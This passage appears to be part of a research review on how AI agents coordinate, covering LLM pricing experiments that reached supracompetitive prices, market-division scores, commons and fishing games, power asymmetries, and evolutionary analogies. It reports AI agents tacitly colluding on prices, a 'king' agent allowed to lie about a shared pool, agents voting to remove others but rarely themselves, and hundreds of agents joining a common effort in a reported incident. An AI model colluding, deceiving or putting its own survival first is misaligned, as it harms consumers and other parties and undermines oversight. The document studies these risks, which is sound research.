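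The sellers in these experiments were copies that had learned together. Keppo and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learners until they settled, then put one member of a pair into the market with a language model. The two never settled in ten runs of 1,000 rounds. In the last round, the lower of their two prices was on average 2% above the competitive price if the Q-learner had stopped learning, and 8% above if it was still learning. Two copies of the language model settled 22% above the competitive price. The language model wrote that it was holding its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learner, which had learned its strategy with another partner, kept changing its price. Hanabi agents also coordinated poorly with partners from another training run.

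There is also some evidence from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors, who found that in places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits the idea that it takes two algorithms to keep prices up. The study doesn't separate the effect of both stations having software from the effect of both having the same software.

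### Copies of one language model

Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learners with two copies of GPT-4. Before each round, each copy received its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for up to the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit, but did not tell it how demand worked or that its competitor was also a program. Language models need no training period for this task, and the copies reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds.

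The agents' profits depended on a few words in the prompt. Agents told not to take actions that "undermine profitability" earned close to monopoly profits. Agents told that pricing below the competitor usually sells more earned an average profit of 28.6, an index of 0.55. When Fish and colleagues repeated the first condition in 2026 with two copies of the newer GPT-5.2, the average profit was 27.2, an index of 0.43. The median run had a higher index, 0.60.

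The researchers also tested why the agents kept prices high. They reset a finished run to an early round, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and reran the simulation. The agent set substantially higher prices than before, so the written concern about price wars does affect what it charges. This supports the explanation that each copy keeps prices high to protect its own future profit, because it expects retaliation if it cuts them. Neither copy has to aim to maximise their combined profit for this to happen.

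A comparison that Keppo and colleagues ran mainly as a baseline shows the same thing more clearly. Their agents were copies of a model based on DeepSeek-R1. Two copies told to value future profit settled at a price of 1.80, while two told to care only about the current round settled at 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner would have charged 1.92 under either instruction, because the market is the same in every round and so the same price always maximises total profit. The patient copies resembled one owner only because each valued its own future profit. The counterfactual claim therefore fails here for total profit, even for two copies of the same model.

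Fish and colleagues saw no such change when they told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is preferable to later profit. The average price was 1.685 with this instruction and 1.689 without it. A single owner wouldn't have changed its price either, but the agents may have ignored a mild hint. They mentioned price wars in their notes more often with the instruction than without it, perhaps because it drew their attention to the future.

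### One model with different instructions

Fish and colleagues then gave one seller the first prompt and the other the second. Both sellers were still GPT-4, so they were variants of one agent. Prices stayed above the competitive level, and both sellers made more than competitive profits. The agent with the first prompt charged more than its rival but less than it had charged against a copy of itself, and the agent with the second prompt earned more.

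Keppo and colleagues varied other factors and ran each pair ten times. The index in this table applies the formula above to prices instead of profits, using 1.47 and 1.92 as the two benchmarks.

| Pair | Price | Price index | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient copies | 1.80 | 0.74 | 195 |
| Two short-sighted copies | 1.47 | 0.00 | 159 |
| Patient and short-sighted | 1.62 | 0.33 | 141 |
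| One sees the rival's past prices, the other doesn't | 1.58 | 0.24 | 151 |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 0.68 | 458 |
| Language model and fixed Q-learner | 1.51 | 0.08 | never |
| Language model and learning Q-learner | 1.58 | 0.25 | never |

The last two rows give the lower of the two sellers' prices in the final round, so they probably understate those pairs a little.

In the third row the sellers had different goals. One was patient and the other short-sighted, and they settled quickly at a price roughly halfway between those of the two pairs of copies. In the fourth row both sellers had the same goal but one was better informed, and prices were lower still. In one run described by Keppo and colleagues, the better-informed seller tried 1.65 to find out whether its rival would follow. The rival couldn't see the invitation and stayed at 1.60, and the informed seller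 eventually settled at 1.55 and took some of the rival's customers. Different information therefore lowered prices at least as much as different goals did.

A difference in size between the two models did little harm, though the pair took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed.

### Models from different developers

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) paired models from different companies, one against one, in a market where two firms each make several goods and choose quantities instead of prices. The firms can avoid competition by dividing the market, so that each makes mostly one good. The researchers scored every run from 0 (no sign of market division) to 4 (severe), based on how far firm specialisation and market concentration exceeded their levels at the competitive equilibrium.

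Without any rules against collusion, pairs of copies averaged scores of 3.20 for Grok-4 Fast, 2.93 for GPT-5 Mini and 2.80 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The mixed pairs averaged 3.60 for GPT with Gemini, 3.13 for Gemini with Grok and 2.93 for Grok with GPT. Agents from different developers divided the market about as much as copies did. The score is a looser measure than the profit-gain index. A single owner would have each firm make what it makes most cheaply and would also limit total output to keep prices up, but the score doesn't show whether the pair limited output. The score would also rise if a firm neglected one of its goods by mistake.

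Lee's experiment allows a closer comparison with a single owner, though it has four sellers instead of two. The sellers used cheap models from four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. All had the same instructions and had reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and a single owner would charge 2.05. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds and measured profits over the last 50.

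When all four sellers used the same model, the index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's figure is negative because its prices drifted to an average of 2.62, well above what a monopolist would charge, rather than because the sellers competed. Its prices never settled in any run.

In the mixed markets in this table, two sellers used one model and two used the other.

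| Models | Average of their same-model markets | Mixed market | First model's sellers | Second model's sellers | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 14 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 1 of 20 |
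| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 | 0.25 | −0.32 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.48 | 0.26 | 2 of 20 |

A mixture of models from two companies had the highest index in the experiment, 0.92, so sellers don't need a common developer to earn nearly what one owner would. Over all markets, the index averaged 0.31 for mixtures and 0.40 for single models, a difference that could easily be chance. On Lee's main test, none of the changes in individual rows survives a correction for multiple comparisons, so the pattern across rows is more informative than any one of them. Adding Gemini raised the index with every partner, while the other three mixtures had lower indices than their component models did alone. A market with one seller from each developer had an index of only 0.02, and half of its runs ended near the competitive level.

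Markets settled in 11 of the 100 runs with GPT, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. GPT's notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices. GPT kept adjusting its price towards theirs, the other sellers treated each change as a move to respond to, and this continued until the run ended.

The sellers in a mixture also didn't share the proceeds evenly. In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek's sellers an index of 0.87 and Gemini's 0.59, although Gemini kept the price up. Lee compares this to price leadership among human firms, where the leader holds a high price and the followers sell more just below it. With GPT-4's two prompts, the cheaper seller also earned more. A single owner of identical products would have had no reason to price them differently.

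### Did the sellers find the best price or stop near it?

The index of 0.92 may be weaker evidence for the outcome claim than it looks, since Lee's other data suggest that prices stayed high because the agents opened high and later rarely responded to undercuts. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, whatever their partners were. Both prices are above the monopoly level, so prices fell at first, but the fall mostly ended within about 30 rounds. After that, Gemini answered a fresh undercut with a cut of its own only 22% of the time, and Claude did so 18% of the time.

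On the way down to 2.05, a seller that lowers its price raises its own profit and usually the total profit as well. Below 2.05, a cut can still help the seller but lowers the total. If three sellers hold 2.05 and the fourth drops to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 while each of the others' falls to 0.08. Gemini and Claude stopped at about the price where a single owner would have stopped, though a purely selfish seller that feared no retaliation would have kept cutting. They may have been avoiding a price war, or they may just have stopped changing their prices.

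Four of the 20 runs with only Gemini point to the second possibility. In these runs the market stuck at the sellers' opening price of 3.00, where each earned about 0.03. Each would have earned 0.20 if all four had moved to 2.05, and a seller that moved there alone would have earned about 0.46. The sellers were therefore maximising neither their individual earnings nor their joint earnings. The agents wrote in their notes that this was a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave, but any one of them could have increased its earnings more than tenfold by cutting its price alone.

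Some of the high prices may not have been accidents. Fish and colleagues have causal evidence that concern about price wars raised GPT-4's prices. They also expressed all money in three different scales, so a tendency to pick a particular round number is a less likely explanation for their results. Lee used only one market with one set of costs. A better test would change the cost of production halfway through a run. A single owner would move to the new monopoly price, while sellers that had stopped near the old one would keep their prices the same.

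The separately built agents may also not have been very separate. Lee gave all the agents the same instructions and the same kind of memory, as did Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Fish and colleagues varied the instructions but kept the model the same. None of these experiments used agents that differed in both developer and instructions, as real competitors' agents would. Keppo and colleagues add that language models learn from text that includes textbook accounts of competition between a few sellers, so two companies' models may have been trained on the same advice. The language model and the Q-learner had the least in common, and their behaviour never settled.

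Still, the mixed pairs coordinated far better on prices than language models did on a lamp signal in the Cat & Dog game. Prices have a natural order, and every seller sees the others' prices and can respond in the next round.

### Groups that coordinate without talking

Repeated feedback can also organise agents that cannot observe each other. Christoph Riedl tested this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), ten language-model agents made guesses without knowing the group's size or each other's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the group's guesses as a whole were too high or too low.

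All members want the same thing in this task, but they can fail if they all behave identically. Suppose the target is 100, the group's guess is the sum of its members' guesses, and all ten members guess 12. The total is 120. If everyone lowers their guess by 5, the total falls to 70, and if everyone then raises it by 5, the total returns to 120. The group would hit the target if four members lowered their guesses by 5 and six kept theirs, so it needs members who respond differently to the same feedback.

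Riedl's measure tests for this difference by splitting up the information that agents carry about what the group will do next. *Redundancy* is information that each agent carries by itself. If two agents always move together and the total rises whenever they guess high, either agent's guess is enough to predict whether the total will rise. *Synergy* is information available only from the agents jointly. Suppose instead that each agent guesses high or low at random, and the total rises in the next round exactly when their guesses matched. Neither guess alone helps predict whether the total will rise, but the two together determine it, which is one bit of synergy. Agents that merely follow the feedback, each in its own way, should show little synergy.

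Riedl compared three kinds of prompt. With a plain prompt, groups showed strong synergy over time but little alignment between their members. When agents received a persona, they took on more distinct, complementary roles. When they were also told to think about what the other agents might do, the group's behaviour became more stable as well. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups did better when they had both (interaction coefficient 0.24, *p* = 0.014).

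*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* describes the effect of the instruction as a move into a deep basin of attraction. A comparison of prompts can't establish that, and neither could the conversations between two Claude instances. Synergy also doesn't measure whether agents share a goal. In the example with matching guesses, the two agents have a full bit of synergy whether or not they want the total to rise. The experiment suggests that agents can divide up a task without exchanging messages, and that a sentence in the prompt affects how well they do it. Because it compared prompts, it doesn't show whether agents from different developers would find complementary roles as easily.

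Ashery and co-authors reported in 2025 that shared conventions can also arise among language models as they interact. Agents that meet repeatedly can build a convention, as the cooperative Q-learners did, so this result doesn't contradict the failures at Cat & Dog.

The largest recent case of AI agents acting together happened outside a designed coordination experiment. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined a common effort in the July incident at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI built all of the agents, so the case provides little evidence about agents built by different developers.

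## When does apparent alignment between two agents last, and when does it break?

Suppose Ann and Bob each have one unit of effort to divide between a shared project and private work. If they put a total of *S* into the project, each gets a payoff of *A* ln *S* from it, where *A* measures how much is at stake. Each also gets a payoff of 1 per unit of effort spent on private work. They want the same thing from the project, but each would rather the other put in the effort.

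A little more effort from Ann brings her *A*/*S* per unit and costs her 1 per unit, so she adds effort until *S* reaches *A*. Bob does the same. Together they supply *A*, up to their combined limit of 2. An optimiser of their summed payoffs would count the benefit to both, 2*A*/*S* per unit, so it would supply 2*A*, up to the same limit.

| Stakes *A* | The pair supplies | One optimiser would supply |
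|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When *A* is 2 or more, the pair can't be distinguished from a single optimiser by their effort. When *A* is 1, the pair supplies half as much effort as the optimiser would. If they split that effort evenly, each gets a payoff of 0.5, though each would get 0.69 if both gave full effort.

Ann and Bob follow the same rule in every row. They maximise *A* ln *S* − *S*, which is an exact potential, while the optimiser maximises 2*A* ln *S* − *S*. When the stakes, *A*, are high, both functions are highest at full effort, so an observer can think for years that the pair is maximising the wrong one. Effort stays the same as the stakes fall from 10 to 2, and starts to drop only below 2. Ann and Bob can then also disagree about how to divide the work, which they couldn't when both were working at full effort.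 When *A* is 1, any division that adds up to 1 is an equilibrium, including one in which Ann does everything and gets 0 while Bob gets 1.

If each of them also gives weight *a* to the other's payoff, they supply (1 + *a*)*A*, up to 2. (Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, concern doesn't have to pass a threshold to affect what they supply.) An observer who sees full effort can therefore infer only that (1 + *a*)*A* is at least 2. Two selfish people with *A* at 2 look the same as two people with *A* at 1 who care about each other as much as themselves. Halving the stakes doesn't separate them, because both pairs then supply 1. An observer has to know the stakes as well as the effort to tell them apart. A pair that supplies 1 is selfish if *A* is 1, but if *A* is 0.5, they care about each other as much as themselves.

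*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) gives an example in which AI agents acting for a charity, two governments and a logistics company all want to deliver medical aid after an earthquake. But the charity wants the aid to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the company wants to keep costs down. These differences would hardly matter if there were enough aircraft and medicine for everyone. Carichon and colleagues conclude that alignment between agents shifts as they interact, so checking it once is not enough.

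### What scarcity reveals

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment that varied scarcity directly. Two learning programs moved around a grid and collected apples, which were worth 1 each and grew back after a delay. Each program could also fire a beam, which earned nothing in itself, but two hits removed the other program from the game for a while. After 40 million training steps, programs trained with scarce apples or long removals fired often, while those trained with plenty of apples and short removals fired less. If apples grew back faster than one program could collect them, it gained nothing by removing the other. An apple was worth the same in every version, so peaceful behaviour when apples were plentiful was weak evidence of how the same learners would behave in a shortage.

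Programs that gave more weight to future rewards fired more often, because removing a rival brings rewards later. Patience had the opposite effect on the sellers, who kept their prices high to avoid later retaliation. Patience favours whichever behaviour brings more reward later, and this can be aggression.

Studies with language models use larger groups, usually of copies of one model. The best known, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), gave five agents a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, then saw what everyone had taken and talked about it. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the limit of 100 tons, so the group could take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock fell below 5 tons, fishing ended. The study also ran the same game as stories about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

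GPT-4o groups did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4 in only 1, and most of the other models never succeeded. But these collapses are weak evidence of conflicting goals, because many agents apparently failed to work out how to keep the fish from running out. When Piatti and colleagues asked models on their own how much to take, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. In another test, they added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the most it could take without shrinking the stock if everyone took the same amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average, although the agents' goals had not changed.

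A collapse is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the group could have avoided it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) therefore compares groups of language models against both a social planner, who manages the resource for everyone, and open access, where users do not cooperate.

Rehm (2026) studied the shortage itself in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* Five agents each need 7 fish a round, or 35 in total, and an agent drops out for good if its catch and savings don't cover its 7. In some runs the agents could write laws as short programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. The table gives the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. Each figure covers 40 runs, five for each of eight models.

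| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Lawmaking seemed to help when fish were plentiful, though the gain is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It made almost no difference in a shortage. A catch of 28 can feed four agents, so the group could save most of its members by removing one early. Across all three lakes, 16.9% of proposed laws would have removed a named agent, but only 1.6% of those passed.

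Rehm then held one such law fixed and asked agents to vote on their own removal, adding different notes to the prompt. He compares results across lakes for five of these notes. Among those five, approval differed by at most 9 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but by nearly 90 under fatal scarcity. Agents prompted to have very different attitudes voted much the same way until there were too few fish for everyone, just as selfish and caring pairs behave much the same way when the stakes are high.

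Spare resources can also restore apparent solidarity. When the group facing fatal scarcity started with 100 fish in a common treasury, 11 of 40 runs ended without starvation, and the group kept all five members in 10 of those. Groups whose agents reasoned at greater length also avoided starvation in 11 of 40 runs, but removed at least one member each time, so the survival rate alone doesn't distinguish the two sets of groups.

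### A measure that works until both agents push on it

Two agents can also fail together when they really want the same thing. Agents often pursue a goal through a proxy that is easier to measure, and the proxy may stop tracking the goal once someone optimises it hard enough (Goodhart's law). *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes versions of this failure that require more than one agent.

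Suppose Ann and Bob share a garden, want the largest possible harvest, and judge their progress by how much fertiliser they have used. Each of the first ten bags adds 1 to the harvest, and every bag after that takes 1 away. Neither can carry more than eight bags. Working alone, either of them would harvest 8 and find that more fertiliser had always helped. Together they use 16 bags and harvest 4. A single gardener who could carry 16 bags and used the same measure would make the same mistake, but would discover it in the first full trial, while separate trials of Ann and Bob would never reveal it.

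*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns organisations not to infer that a group of agents is safe because each member is, even if they configure all the agents themselves.

In another of Manheim's models, each agent sees only its own contribution to a total that must stay below some threshold. His example is overfishing, where each group watches its local catch while the fish population they all depend on approaches collapse. Agents with identical goals can also waste resources by bidding against each other. If two research teams get laboratory time in proportion to their bids, they get half each whether both bid 1 or both bid 5, but the higher bids leave them with less money for research.

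Manheim's real example of a runaway pair is two pricing programs on Amazon that raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Suppose one program always charges 1% less than the other, which always charges 25% more than the first. Each round of updates raises the prices by about 24%, and a $50 book passes $20 million after 61 rounds. Both rules use the rival's price as a guide to what buyers will pay, which makes sense only as long as the rival's price depends on buyers.

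### One member gets a better offer, or more power

A pair can also stop acting as one optimiser because private work becomes more attractive to one member. Suppose *A* is 3, so Ann and Bob both give everything to the project, and somebody then offers Bob more for his private work. Once it pays more than 1.5 per unit, he starts to give the project less. At 2 he gives half his effort, and at 3 he gives none. Ann still gives everything, and Bob values the project as much as before. An optimiser of their summed payoffs would have kept both at full effort until Bob's private work paid more than 3.

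Power can change the result in a similar way. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) put four copies of a language model in charge of a shared pool of $120. After each of 12 rounds, the money left in the pool doubled, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 was left. An agent that took $3 gained 1 point but lowered each agent's share of the remaining pool, including its own, by 0.75 points. It therefore gained 0.25 points overall, while the other three lost a total of 2.25.

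In one version, all four agents had equal power and could take up to $30 each. In another, one agent was a "boss", who had the same limit but chose last, after seeing what the others took. In a third, a "king" also chose last and could take everything that was left. In the final version, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table gives the percentage of runs, out of five, in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

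| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For GPT-5, removing the limit on one agent turned five successes into five failures. The reason is unclear because its kings and bosses both took an average of about 37% of what the others had left. The kings' share varied much more between runs, so a few large withdrawals may have caused the failures.

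A group can also survive without acting as one optimiser. A single optimiser of total points would take nothing, and the group would earn 1,440 points. Four equal copies of GPT-5 found a sustainable limit but earned only 925, close to the 960 they would get by taking half the pool every round.

A new member can have a similar effect. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents establish their habits for three months, then added a fifth that cared only about its own profit. The number of runs that survived fell from 8 of 15 to 5 of 15. That difference could easily be chance, but the catches also became much less equal. The newcomer had not seen the earlier months, so its ignorance of the group's habits may have mattered as well as its goal. In one run, it began with large catches and reduced them after discussions with the others.

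### A partner that adapts

A partner may also change its behaviour because of how the first agent treats it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that mainstream AI development neglects this. They call an approach solipsistic if it treats the rest of the world as fixed, for example by training a system on old data and scoring it on tests that don't react to it. In their opening scenario, set in 2027, competing AI systems make false restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and people go without dinner while officially full restaurants have empty tables.

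A policy is called self-undermining if the change that most improves its performance on past data lowers its performance once others have adapted. Suppose *n* false bookings would gain a system's users 10*n* if restaurants did not react, but the restaurants' reaction reduces this gain by *n*². The real gain, 10*n* − *n*², peaks at 25 with five false bookings. With eight, the gain predicted from past data is 80, but the real gain is only 16.

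Trivedi and colleagues prove that this happens if the others adapt strongly enough, but the proof assumes that their adaptation hurts the system they are adapting to. In the effort model, it can help that system instead. When *A* is 1, Ann and Bob can each supply 0.5 and get 0.5. If Ann stopped working and Bob carried on as before, she would get only 0.31. But Bob's best response is to supply the whole 1 himself, which gives Ann 1 and leaves him with 0. Ann gains from exploiting Bob only because he adapts. Interacting can therefore leave just one side worse off, just as one of two networks could reach its target while its partner stayed biased.

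Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable system may fail to predict and plan for how others will adapt, because deploying it creates situations with no precedent and people change their behaviour when they know something is predicting it. A system that models a partner who is also modelling it must also stop the regress somewhere, which means treating part of the partner's behaviour as fixed.

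Some predictions remain true when everybody knows them, so the point about people who know of the prediction is less damaging than it looks. If Ann and Bob both expect to meet at the opera, both go. But they could just as well both expect to meet at the football, and each can predict what follows from either expectation without knowing which one the other holds. This supports Trivedi and colleagues' view of cooperation as a process by which several parties settle on one good equilibrium among many.

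The experiments give some support to both sides. Capability helped in the fishing game, where only the larger models ever succeeded, and models that were better at predicting what others would do made the resource last longer. But greater capability did not reliably preserve cooperation once one agent had much more power than the others. With a king in charge, GPT-5 failed in every run, while the older GPT-4o always succeeded.

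The reply is most convincing if the system has learned with partners that adapt, as Trivedi and colleagues also recommend. They argue against one way of building AI, so their argument doesn't rule out a cooperative superintelligence built differently. Training with adaptive partners may still not be enough, since Q-learners that had learned their prices together never settled when one of them was matched with a language model.

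### Repeated dealings and enforcement

Trivedi and colleagues accept that competition can favour cooperative systems without any special effort, provided that agents meet repeatedly, recognise each other, and can punish each other or earn a reputation. They argue that AI systems often lack these conditions, because they deal through intermediaries and their developers can retrain them or run them under another name.

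The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a rough idea of how much repetition cooperation needs. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. A defector gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If *d* is the chance that the agents play another round and remember the last one, the expected loss is 2*d*/(1 − *d*), so cooperating does at least as well as defecting when *d* is at least 1/2. If the agents have a 70% chance of meeting again and a 70% chance of recognising each other when they do, *d* is 49%, which is just too low.

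A known last round weakens the incentive further, because nobody can punish what happens in it. In the successful runs that Borah describes in detail, one with GPT-4o and one with o3, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last. The eleven rounds of restraint were compatible with the king having aimed to take the money from the start.

Enforcement works by changing what an agent gains from serving itself. In the effort model, suppose an outside authority takes half of what Ann and Bob earn from private work. Each now gives up only 0.5 per unit of effort on the project, so together they supply 2*A*, up to 2. Although Ann and Bob still care only about themselves, this is exactly what one optimiser of their original payoffs would supply, whatever the stakes.

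But someone has to be willing to apply the rules. Rehm's agents often wrote laws without naming anyone, and found out whom a law would remove only after a trial run. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own proposal 85% of the time if the law removed another agent and 3% if it removed the model itself. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote avoided this problem, and every removal took effect. But only 6 of 40 groups facing fatal scarcity survived without starvation under this system, compared with 1 of 40 under majority voting, and the difference was not significant.

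Timing may explain part of this. All 7 groups that first removed a member in the opening three rounds survived without starvation, compared with 1 of the 6 that waited until round 6 or later. These samples are small, and the groups that acted early may already have been doing better.

### Shared fate

Evolutionary biologists have studied the same problem in groups of organisms. In 2009, Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen gave strict conditions under which a group counts as a single maximising agent. The group qualifies if its members are clones, so that it makes no genetic difference which of them reproduces, or if something fully represses competition between them. Selection between groups is not enough, because selection within a group can still favour members who gain at the others' expense.

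A small model shows the effect of both conditions. Two animals share food worth 1, and each chooses how hard to fight for it, from 0 to 1. Fighting destroys a fraction of the food equal to their average effort, and they divide the rest in proportion to their efforts. In equilibrium both choose 1/2, so they destroy half the food and get a quarter each. Two clones that each value the other's food as much as their own would barely fight.

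Now suppose a rule divides a fraction *r* of the surviving food equally, and they can fight only over the rest. Each then fights at a level of (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*). They destroy a third of the food when *r* is 1/2, 9% when it is 0.9, and none when it is 1. Partial repression can bring a pair close to the best joint result, even though only *r* = 1 meets Gardner and Grafen's condition. Copies don't meet the condition about clones if each has its own score to maximise, as the copies of GPT-4 that competed on price did.

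Samir Okasha and Cédric Paternotte re-examined these conditions in 2012. They argued that the link between selection and maximisation can be understood in two ways, with different implications for groups, and that it also matters how one separates selection on groups from selection on individuals. A classic example from the biologist George Williams shows why the method of separation matters. A herd of fast deer may escape wolves more often than a slow herd simply because each deer is fast.

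Under the Price equation, the accounting method behind Gardner and Grafen's argument, the faster herd's success would count as selection between groups. An alternative, contextual analysis, tests whether the herd makes any difference to a deer once its own speed is accounted for. Here it would find no group effect. Its weakness is that it can find a group effect even when all herds do equally well. If every herd raises ten fawns, for example, a fast deer has more of them in a slow herd than in a fast one. As with the fast herd, two agents may do well together only because each is capable.

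In plants, the interests of mitochondria and the cell nucleus mostly coincide. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, carry a few genes of their own. Neither they nor the nucleus can survive without the plant, so both benefit from anything that helps it grow and set more seed. But in most flowering plants, mitochondria pass to the next generation only through seeds, while nuclear genes also travel in pollen.

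Suppose a plant produces 10 seeds and its pollen fathers 10 more on other plants. A mutation in the mitochondria stops the pollen and frees enough resources for 3 extra seeds. The mitochondria now reach 13 seeds instead of 10. A nuclear gene has a 50% chance of being in each seed, so its expected number of copies falls from 10 to 6.5. The mitochondria benefit if the plant makes even one extra seed, but the nucleus benefits only if it makes more than 10.

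Mitochondrial mutations that stop a plant from making working pollen occur in many species, and nuclear genes that restore the pollen have often spread in response. The plant's genes then appear to share one interest again, though the plant still carries both the mutation and the gene that suppresses it. Breeding it with a different population can separate the two. In crosses between two species of monkeyflower, some hybrids inherit one species' mitochondria without the matching restorer genes and produce no working pollen.
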